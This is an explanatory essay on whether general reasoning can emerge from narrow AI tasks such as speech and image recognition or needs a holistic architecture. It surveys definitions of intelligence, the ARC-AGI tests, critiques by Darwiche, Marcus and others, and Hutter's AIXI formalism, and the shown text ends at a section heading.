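# Can general reasoning emerge from narrow AI tasks such as speech and image recognition, or does it need a whole architecture?

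## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A text-to-speech program can read these two sentences aloud correctly: "No train leaves after ten. The half past eleven will get you home." A listener notices that the second contradicts the first. The contradiction doesn't affect the program's pronunciation, because turning letters into sound rarely depends on whether a sentence follows from the one before it.

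In the 2010s, when artificial intelligence (AI) had its great successes in speech and vision, people debated whether skill at pronouncing text, recognising speech or labelling photographs could grow into the ability to notice such a contradiction. Around 2017 and 2018, several writers argued that these successes would level off near human ability and would not lead to general intelligence. Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ben Goertzel had each proposed designing for general intelligence from the start. Developers then took another route by training language models on one very broad prediction task at an ever larger scale.

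The argument depends mainly on three terms. An *interface-level task* converts between signals from the world and a machine's symbols, as in recognising speech, labelling images or reading text aloud. *General-purpose reasoning* means drawing correct conclusions and solving new problems across many fields, including problems unlike those in training. A *holistic architecture* is a design meant from the start to cover all of intelligence (learning, memory, planning, goals) rather than one task.

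Even a narrow task like reading aloud sometimes depends on what the text is about. In "He walked to the bow", the last word is pronounced one way on a ship and another at an archery range. Usually, though not always, a few neighbouring words are enough to determine the pronunciation, which is why a program can read aloud very well without understanding anything.

Some measures of general intelligence score the senses separately from reasoning. One by Hendrycks and colleagues, described in Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), divides cognition into ten abilities, including seeing, hearing and on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, got zero for both senses and still scored 27% overall. Fourati objects that averaging the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Under a family of averages that penalize weak abilities more heavily,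 GPT-4 drops to 7% and its successor GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. A reader who shares the objection will want a system to be competent in every ability, as the designers of holistic architectures do, but the measure assesses what a system can do, not how it should be built.

### Three claims that often run together

The doubt that interface-level tasks lead to reasoning can mean any of the following:

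(a) The task claim: the task does not require reasoning.

(b) The transfer claim: what a system learns on the task does not help it with other tasks.

(c) The method claim: the learning method cannot produce reasoning on any task.

A person can accept any one of these claims and deny the other two. For example, someone may think that fur texture and ear shape are enough for a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and so accept the task claim. The same person can grant that the edge and shape detectors the program learned will help it read X-rays, and that the same training on mathematical proofs would produce reasoning.

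Someone can hold the transfer claim about chess without holding the task claim. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. Someone who agrees with him denies the task claim for chess, but may still believe that what a program learns from chess won't help it with anything else. They may also expect the same learning method to do better on a broader task. There was evidence for the transfer claim. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wrote that, to his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from the company DeepMind, had found no application outside board games.

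François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought Newell was wrong about the task as well. He wrote that people do use all those abilities to play chess, but that a machine can win by searching through moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Chollet wrote that its makers learned little about human thought from it. Until someone built such a machine, chess clearly seemed to require those abilities.

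Translation can illustrate the method claim. Someone may hold that good translation takes reasoning, and that what a network learns from it also helps with writing summaries, but believe that a network fitted to examples can only fill in the gaps between them. On that view, the network will fail wherever reasoning matters, in translation and in everything else. Chollet came close to this position in 2019. He compared the neural networks of the day to a lookup table that responds to each new input with the answer stored for the nearest known input. With enough examples, such a table will "solve" any video game, but it generalises only as far as its fixed rule for what counts as near allows. He left open that methods derived from these networks might one day do better.

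The distinction matters because each claim needs different evidence. A single network that demonstrably reasons, on any task, refutes the method claim but not the other two. Testing the transfer claim requires comparing systems with and without the extra training. A program that does the task without reasoning proves the task claim, but a program that reasons shows only that the task permits reasoning, because a later program might do the task without reasoning.

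### How a network learns

A neural network is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Engineers then feed in an example, such as a photograph, and the network returns a probability for each possible label. A number called the *loss* measures how bad the answer was. The training program uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next examples. After many millions of rounds the outputs are good, although nobody has written down how to do the task. Training readily produces shortcuts because any set of weights that lowers the loss is acceptable. Chollet mentions image networks that learned to detect surface textures when their designers had hoped for an understanding of objects.

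The usual penalty for prediction is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to what actually came next. In bits, this is −log₂ *p*. The penalty is 1 bit if the network gave the right word a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave one quarter, and about 10 bits if it gave one in a thousand. It is zero if the network was completely certain of the right word and infinite if it gave that word a probability of zero, so overconfidence can lead to very large penalties. The probabilities of successive words multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the penalty for a whole page is the sum of the penalties for its words.

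A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a large and varied body of data. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the same procedure for a shorter time on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. *Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. The system tries something, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training program makes the actions or answers that scored well more likely. There may be no example answer to copy. The reward can be for winning a chess game or for reaching the correct final answer to a mathematics problem.

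*Transfer* is improvement on one task that results from training on another. To measure it, a researcher can take two copies of a network, train one of them on a different task first, then train both on the same task and compare their performance. Pretraining a language model relies heavily on transfer, because the model is trained to continue text such as web pages and almost everyone wants to use it for something else.

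The stages also make the claim about the learning method ambiguous. "The learning method" may mean next-word prediction alone, prediction followed by reward, or any adjustment of weights by small steps. An argument against prediction alone does not necessarily apply to the other two.

### Problems that would need all of intelligence

Some tasks seem to require general intelligence. Researchers call a problem *AI-complete* if it does, so that a machine able to solve it could also solve the other problems of AI. The name is modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation, where a fast method for one such problem would yield a fast method for a whole class. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to define the idea formally. Under his definition, a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a reasonably quick mechanical procedure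 can convert every other problem that people can solve into it.

The Turing test is his leading example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss. In 1950 he replaced it with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The judge may bring up anything, so any problem can be turned into a question for the computer. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives this as the reason for calling the test AI-complete. This reasoning holds only if the judge asks the hard questions, since five minutes of small talk with a lenient judge is a much easier task.

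Translation is the other classic candidate. To translate "The cake did not fit in the tin because it was too wide" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" refers to the cake (masculine) or the tin (feminine). If "wide" were "narrow", "it" would refer to the tin, and the pronoun would change gender. The translator cannot work this out from grammar and has to know that a thing must be smaller than what it goes into. Since a text can be about anything, the knowledge that translation may require has no obvious limit.

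But machines now translate well, and researchers used to list computer vision as AI-complete too. The likeliest explanation seems to be that the argument for AI-completeness concerns a *perfect* solver, while everyday scores are averages. If one sentence in a hundred needs the cake-and-tin sort of inference, a program incapable of it can still score close to 99%. High scores therefore don't show that machines have become generally intelligent or that the problems were never AI-complete. The same applies to interface-level tasks, where shortcuts handle most cases but fail on a small remainder. Speech recognition may require reasoning for the last fraction of a per cent, but not for the results that made headlines.

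### Two meanings of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that an intelligent agent copes with a range of situations that nobody can fully anticipate, rather than one fixed and known setting. Under their definition, which they also expressed as a formula, an agent's intelligence depends on its success. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they call the suggestion that a definition should mention limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong".

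Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given what was built into it (its priors), how much practice it got (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with hand-written knowledge or unlimited data. For example, OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

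The same machine can rate high under one definition and low under the other. Suppose every existing narrow program, including translators, game players and image labellers, were combined into one system that switches between them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, points out that this system would already outperform any single person by Legg's standard, which averages performance over all possible problems. By Chollet's standard it would have almost no intelligence, because it learns nothing new and the intelligence it displays is its engineers'. Chollet presents his definition as useful, not as the only true one. A sceptical dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it, which seems about right.

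Several researchers argue that people are not generally intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution fitted us for a narrow set of tasks and that we cannot perceive our own blind spots. On their account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper. If a baby's optic nerve were cut and its million fibres reconnected in a fixed but random order, the child would never learn to see properly, even though all the information would still arrive. Chollet adds that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one.

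Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those. They seem to have the stronger argument about human limits, but it matters little for the question here. General-purpose reasoning, as defined above, has to work across many fields and beyond the training examples, but it doesn't have to be universal.

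### The ARC-AGI tests

To go with his definition, Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver sees a few worked examples (3.3 on average), each pairing an input grid with an output grid, and then a new input grid. In one puzzle, the input shows part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the output the line continues until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The solver is not told this rule and must work it out from the examples. It then has three attempts to produce the output for the new input from scratch, with the right height and width and every cell correct.

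The puzzles involve no language, and the only knowledge of the world they require is what Chollet considers close to innate in people: objects, simple goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the rule rather than seeing the grid, so the test is close to the reverse of an interface-level task. The original evidence on human ability was thin, showing only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that success on the test predicts success at anything else.

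ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires applying several rules at once or in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes version 3 as a change from static to interactive reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the solver plays a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid by pressing a few keys and sometimes clicking a cell. The solver isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting, and each action counts against it.

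The score divides a good human player's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result, so a machine that takes 100 moves to finish a level the person finished in 10 earns (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed the first time they saw it. Frontier models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026 and far higher within six months.

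All three versions depend on the puzzles being new to the solver, and the Foundation believes that versions 1 and 2 no longer meet this condition. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of bare numbers, the model's working referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Developers can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. A high score may then come from extensive practice, which Chollet designed the test to exclude.

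## The argument that speech and image tasks stop at human limits

The argument against speech and vision as a route to general intelligence goes as follows:

1. People set the standard. They write the labels that a network learns from, or they judge how good its output is.
2. Once the output is as good as people can perceive, there is no improvement left to measure, and nobody has a reason to pay for more.
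3. A network can learn to turn signals into symbols, or symbols into signals, without reasoning.
4. So even complete success at these tasks leaves general intelligence where it was.

Different people argued for different steps around 2017 and 2018, and no single writer seems to have argued for all four. At least one of them accepted the conclusion but denied that progress stops at the human level.

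The second step describes a *perceptual ceiling*, the point at which people can no longer tell a system's output from the human standard, so their ratings stop reflecting improvement. The ceiling answers the possible objection that a network that labels most photographs without reasoning could still learn to reason later, when only the hard photographs remain and shortcuts no longer work. If improvement stops mattering at the human level, training may never reach that stage.

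### Whether human ability is a limit

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), an engineering manual, comes closest to the first two steps of the argument. It explains why teams make faster progress on tasks that people do well. People can supply accurate labels. They can also help engineers understand errors. When a program writes that a recipe calls for "a pear of apples", an engineer can ask how a listener knows the word is "pair", and use the answer to improve the program. Human accuracy also provides a target. If the program gets 10% of cases wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, the team knows it can cut the program's error rate by at least 8 percentage points. Once the program does better than people, engineers struggle to find examples that it clearly gets wrong, and progress usually slows.

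Slower progress isn't enough for the argument, which needs progress to stop at human limits. Ng also explains how a team can continue past the human average. Suppose that on a set of noisy recordings, people have a 10% error rate and the program has an 8% error rate. People may still be better at following very fast speech, so the team can use human transcripts of fast speech to improve the program. People can keep helping in this way until there is nothing they do better than the program. Ng is giving engineering advice and draws no conclusion about general intelligence.

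It is also unclear which people set the limit. In Ng's example of diagnosis from X-rays, someone with a little training gets 15% wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use the team as the standard, so a program with 4% errors would be better than an experienced doctor but still below human level.

When a program is scored against labels that people wrote, outscoring people may mean very little. Suppose half the labellers count a cartoon cat as a cat and half don't. A program can score higher than the average labeller by learning which convention the labels follow, without getting any better at recognizing images. In a later letter, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng advises teams in this position to look for more consistent labels rather than just trying to outscore the people who wrote them.

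Others saw no reason for progress to stop near human ability. Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), wrote that the human level is "not a magical stopping point". His main evidence was DeepMind's tests of its Go program, AlphaGo, on different amounts of hardware. More hardware alone raised the program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. Brundage thought this might mean that human players cover only a small part of the possible range of skill, so an improving program would be near human level only briefly. On Atari video games, programs were close to human scores for a short time around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average was roughly six times the human score.

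But success in a game doesn't depend on anyone's perception, whereas the naturalness of a synthetic voice does. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a stronger program can keep beating a weaker one long after no person can beat either. Brundage also mentioned image tests and some speech tests on which programs had beaten the human score. He forecast a 60% chance that speech recognition would beat the average person on most recognised benchmarks by the end of 2017, but added that this wouldn't make it perfect. Beating the average person is also easier than reaching the limit of what anyone can hear.

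In January 2017 Sarah Constantin compared trends across several fields to see how much had changed with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In games she found steady gains that followed computing power. Chess programs' ratings had risen roughly linearly, apart from a jump in 2008 that she attributed to hardware. Deep learning had contributed almost nothing to chess, and the one deep-learning chess program she mentioned played about as well as programs from the late 1990s. In Go, exponential growth in hardware produced a roughly linear rise in rating. Each rating point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so she counted the linear rise as exponential improvement in performance.

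Speech and image recognition followed a different pattern, with deep learning bringing a sudden jump in 2011 for speech and 2012 for images. Speech recognition then kept improving but was still far from human accuracy, while image recognition seemed to level off as it approached human accuracy. In language, she found no sign that deep learning beat the existing trend. Programs that didn't use deep learning had become about as good at SAT analogy questions as the average US college applicant. In translation, people rated Google's new neural system much better than its predecessor, but the automatic scores, which count words shared with a reference translation, showed no clear gain.

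Constantin later withdrew her claim that progress in image recognition had levelled off, which would have been her best evidence for a ceiling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten near the top. When errors are plotted on a logarithmic scale, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady apart from one jump. The correction doesn't affect her findings about games or language.

Chollet also wrote, in December 2017, that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted this at the start of *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a critique of the field. Chollet didn't give a cause in that remark. Returns diminish when people can no longer perceive the improvement, but they also diminish for reasons unrelated to the limits of human perception, such as when labelled data gets scarce or researchers have used up the easy ideas.

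### Learning the task without reasoning

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the fullest case for the third step in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). The paper contrasts two ways to find a dog and a hat in a photograph. In the model-based approach, a program uses knowledge about dogs and hats to reason about what the photograph shows. In the function-based approach, a network learns to connect pixels with labels. Students do this on a small scale when they fit a curve to measurements from a physics experiment.

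For any behaviour, intelligent or not, there is a function that describes it, because a function only has to connect what an agent senses with what it does. Darwiche asks whether the function for a given task is compact enough to fit in a network, and whether the available data are enough to find it. For several tasks in vision, speech and language, both turned out to be true, which surprised even machine learning researchers. He concluded that these successes reveal more about the tasks than about neural networks, which is the task claim introduced earlier.

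To show what a function leaves out, he describes a balloon that lifts a lever when someone blows air into it. A student can measure the air and the height of the lever many times and fit a curve that predicts the height from the air. The curve can't predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because pinching was never one of its inputs. A person who knows how the device works can predict it immediately.

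Darwiche's best-known argument is that seeing, navigating, and recognizing or imitating speech can't require human intelligence, because animals without it can do these things. He cites an observation by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of cause and effect, that eagles and snakes see better than any machine but can't build a telescope. Cats also navigate better than self-driving cars, dogs react to human speech, and African grey parrots imitate it impressively.

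The comparison works better for vision than for speech. A dog can respond to familiar words and a parrot can reproduce sounds, but neither can write down a sentence it has never heard, as a speech recognition program does. The eagle example also counts against the idea that human eyesight is a natural limit on vision, because eagles can see things that no person can.

One listener objected that no animal can play Go. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo combined neural networks with decades-old techniques, including search through possible moves and learning from games against itself. He didn't know whether a single learned function of practical size could play Go at a competitive level. Brundage had reported a year earlier that AlphaGo, with its search switched off, still outperformed every earlier program that used search, which suggests that learned functions can account for much of a program's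 strength.

Darwiche also thinks the standard for success has dropped. Early researchers in machine translation measured how far a program fell short of 100% accuracy, because a mistake in translated intelligence could cause a political crisis. By 2017 people mostly used translation programs on web pages, where even a flawed translation helps a reader who knows no French. Telephone systems that recognise speech are useful even though they often fail on an accent or an unusual phrase and then pass the caller to a human operator. A camera that focuses on faces is still useful if it misses one now and then.

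In 2017 he called this "moving the goalposts". In the revised version of October 2018 he wrote more mildly of a gradual shift in the field's objectives and of new uses that tolerate a lack of intelligence. In both versions he considers the change useful as long as nobody mistakes it for progress towards the original goal.

This argument differs from the idea that customers stop paying at the perceptual ceiling, because Darwiche's customers accept much less than human accuracy. If he is right, commercial pressure can run out long before a program meets the cases that require understanding, wherever the ceiling is. The argument's weakness is that some customers are less tolerant. A hospital that uses speech recognition for prescriptions needs to know whether the doctor said fifteen or fifty. Darwiche himself asked how well learned functions would do under stricter requirements, and thought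 it was too early to tell. In 2018 he added that nothing so far ruled out learned functions for higher cognitive tasks, so he accepts the task claim but not the method claim.

Constantin speculated that deep learning itself might be best suited to sensory data, meaning images and sound rather than symbols, partly because the networks used for images seemed to her to resemble the brain's sensory cortex. Her guess is easy to test on text, which consists of symbols.

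Constantin found another hint in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. DeepMind's program learned the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. But its paddle moved jerkily instead of going straight to where the ball would land, and she concluded that the program had not learned the law of reflection. This is weak evidence because the reward depended only on the score, so jerky movements would not have lowered it even if the program could predict the ball's path perfectly.

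Marcus describes a better test of the same point. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a successor to DeepMind's program, and it failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Such small changes shouldn't have mattered much if the program had learned what a wall and a paddle are. Reading programs had a similar problem. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages used to test sixteen programs on answering questions, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

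Marcus thinks speech recognition suits deep learning because it is a closed problem. The network sorts a wide range of sounds into a limited set of categories, and it gets plenty of labelled examples that resemble the test data. Marcus grants that under these conditions researchers can largely solve speech recognition and some aspects of image recognition. His examples of open problems, whose answers no training set contains, include how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes and whether to study mathematics or neuroscience.

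Marcus also rejects Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, at once or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. He points out that people can understand a sentence that quickly, but machines at the time could not do so reliably. If so, how quickly people do a task is a poor guide to whether it requires reasoning.

Marcus's main evidence about the method is an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy those and some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 there. Larger networks with more layers did no better.

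People would almost certainly guess that the rule is to copy the number, but copying every digit except the last and then writing 0 fits the training examples equally well. The experiment shows that these networks lacked the human preference for the simpler rule, but it doesn't show that a network could never acquire that preference from broader training. Marcus thought the larger networks of 2018 still had the same basic problem, and he wanted to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

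He therefore goes further than the four steps require. If he is right about the method, speech and images are no worse as training tasks than any others, because deep learning alone won't produce general reasoning from any task. He also saw no advance towards open-ended inference in networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a video. His broader claim is easier to refute than Darwiche's, since a network that reasoned on any task would count against it.

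### What a solved task would be good for

If a network learns a perceptual task completely, whether this brings general intelligence closer depends on what else the network, or the method that produced it, can do. Brundage observed that the same learning methods had worked on Atari games, robots and dialogue with little adjustment. But he thought researchers had mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems rather than general approaches for building general systems". He wrote that progress on the first doesn't imply substantial progress on the second, which would need transfer between tasks. Constantin quoted the remark and agreed.

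The description remained common for several years. In 2021, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a report from a long-running Stanford study, still classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow.

In Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen imagines that perfect classifiers are as standard a tool for programmers as sorting routines. He asks which other problems programmers could solve with them, and says he is disappointed with his answers. A program that labels every photograph correctly can't necessarily mark where one object ends and the next begins. A program that can do that for photographs may still lose track of which object is which in video, when objects pass behind each other.

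Nielsen next considers translation, which seems to need far more understanding. To translate a novel well, a translator may have to work out how the author expected readers to feel about one character's reaction to two others. He then supposes that a machine translates difficult mathematics books perfectly, and grants for the sake of argument that it understands the mathematics deeply. Its users still can't ask it a question, and it can't prove a theorem or propose a new one, because it only translates text from one language to another.

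Nielsen sums this up as "interface matters". He uses "interface" to mean the ways someone can get at what a system has learned, which is a different sense from the one in "interface-level task". According to the four steps, the network never learns to reason because the task doesn't demand it. Nielsen's argument doesn't rely on that claim or on the perceptual ceiling. In his example, the machine may have learned to reason about mathematics, but nobody can make use of it. In his view, no narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete, because even a task that demands deep understanding would not be enough.

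Fine-tuning might remove the obstacle. If the translator's understanding of mathematics is in its weights, engineers might turn the translator into a theorem prover with much less work than starting from scratch. Nielsen accepts that such transfer is possible but says someone would have to demonstrate it in each case. His argument also depends on how restricted the task is. If a system's task is to continue any text, a user can ask it a question by writing the question down.

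### The weakest steps

The doubt that general reasoning can emerge from narrow tasks doesn't depend on the claim that speech and image tasks stop at human limits. Brundage denied that progress stops at the human level, but he accepted that success on narrow tasks is weak evidence about general systems. Constantin withdrew the claim about image recognition and still doubted that deep learning was heading for general AI. Darwiche and Marcus focus on what the network has learned, whatever its score, and Nielsen assumes a perfect score.

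A ceiling at human ability is most plausible for speech synthesis, where the aim is to sound right to a listener. It is much less plausible for speech recognition, because an engineer can record someone reading a known text, add noise until no listener can follow it, and still check the program's transcript against the text. Similarly, a biopsy can show what was in an X-ray when doctors could not tell from the image. In both cases, engineers can measure improvement beyond human perception, and customers want it.

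A ceiling at the human level would not rule out reasoning either, because people use reasoning to reach that level. On a bad telephone line, for example, a listener works out a muffled word from what the caller is talking about. As with translation, the third step therefore holds for average scores but is doubtful for the hard cases.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives similar examples for vision in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018). In one, a vision system for cars took a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign after someone had stuck a few pieces of black and white tape on it. A person would hardly make this mistake, because stop signs are red. But the colour a camera records changes with the light. People see the sign as red in shade and at sunset because their visual system allows for shadows and uses knowledge of what colour things ought to be.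 Brooks estimates that human perception relies on perhaps a hundred such tricks, and thinks image labelling covers very little of what human perception does. A network can therefore match people on a labelling test and still be far worse than them at seeing, which leaves a lot of room for improvement before it reaches any limit.

The conclusion is too strong, because it follows from the third step only if the transfer claim is also true. Success at speech and image tasks can also help general reasoning indirectly. Products that recognise speech and faces bring in money for chips, data and researchers, and a future reasoning program could use their output instead of interpreting raw sound and pixels. There was little evidence about direct transfer in early 2017. Constantin looked for estimates of how much systems were improving at generalising from one field to another, and found none.

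## Hutter's approach: intelligence as universal prediction

Whereas Darwiche and Marcus asked how far the methods of existing programs could go, Marcus Hutter asked what a perfectly intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power. He hoped that engineers could work back from the answer to something practical. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problem of AI by itself. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined that task exactly. He offers his agent, AIXI, as a definition of the whole problem.

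AIXI combines a rule for predicting what will happen with a rule for choosing actions.

### Predicting with every program at once

The prediction rule comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Suppose an unknown program is producing a sequence of symbols, and the task is to guess the next one. Solomonoff considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, this would be the probability of their writing exactly that program. Adding up the weights gives Solomonoff's prior:

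$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *x* is a sequence, *p* is a program and ℓ(*p*) is its length. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and *U*(*p*) = *x*\* means that the program's output starts with *x*. The probability that a particular symbol comes next is ξ for the sequence with that symbol appended, divided by ξ for the sequence so far.

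*Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. Suppose, for illustration, that the programs for these two rules are 12 and 20 bits long and that no other program fits. Their weights are then 1/4,096 and 1/1,048,576. The first is 256 times the second, so 10 gets a probability of 256/257, or 99.6%, and 58 gets 0.4%.

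If the next number is 58, the short program is ruled out and the predictor uses the long one from then on. Its log loss on that number is log₂ 257, or about 8 bits, which is the difference in length between the two programs. In general, however long the sequence, the predictor's total log loss can't exceed the length of the shortest program that generates it. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the total loss is at most 1,000 bits, so the predictor's errors must shrink toward zero. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources such as a biased coin, where the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, provided that some program can compute the true ones.

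The rule applies to any data that can be written as a sequence, including numbers, words and pictures, which is why Hutter calls the prediction universal.

### From prediction to action

AIXI lives in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action, and its environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

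$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a* is an action, *r* is a reward, and *e* is everything the environment returns in one step, the observation together with the reward. The current step is *k*, the last step of the agent's life is *m*, and 1:*m* means steps 1 through *m*. The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, taking in actions and returning observations and rewards. The last sum adds Solomonoff's weights for all the programs that agree with everything the agent has experienced and would go on to produce one particular future. The large bracket contains the total reward in that future, from the current step on. The sums over *e* average over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that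 step. "Arg max" gives the action itself rather than its value. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will know the outcome of one action before it chooses the next.

A playground game in *Universal Intelligence* illustrates the need to look several steps ahead. The agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that maximises only its next reward will never climb.

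AIXI's equation does not include deductive reasoning. Hutter regards logic as a limiting case, useful when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, and expects AIXI to learn to reason logically if this helps it collect reward. It would also have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. AIXI is therefore an unusual kind of holistic system, since its reasoning has to emerge from learning. Hutter thought it would be very interesting to show that this happens, and acknowledged that most such claims about AIXI were still unproven.

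The guarantees for prediction also get weaker once an agent has to act. Hutter describes two possible worlds. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and action 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. No agent can be sure of doing well in both, since it can't tell them apart before its first action. Hutter does prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But this is a weak guarantee, because an agent that beats all others in one odd environment and does badly in the rest would also meet it.

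### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter turned the same ideas into the formula behind their definition of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. *E* is the set of all environments μ that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more.

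Deep Blue gets a very low score, according to *Universal Intelligence*, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. They were unsure how people would do, but suspected that they might not score much above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

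Nobody can compute Υ exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the measure's preference for simple ones. That preference rests on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Legg and Hutter defend the principle by noting that intelligence tests already reward it, since a test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 marks 10 as right and 58 as wrong. They grant that following the principle can end badly. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one when the player says "yes", but he will shoot the player for saying "yes" to the thirteenth.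 The intelligent player says "yes" and dies, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive. Their defence shows that people consider a preference for simplicity intelligent, but it doesn't show that the preference will lead to success in the real world.

### The choice of machine

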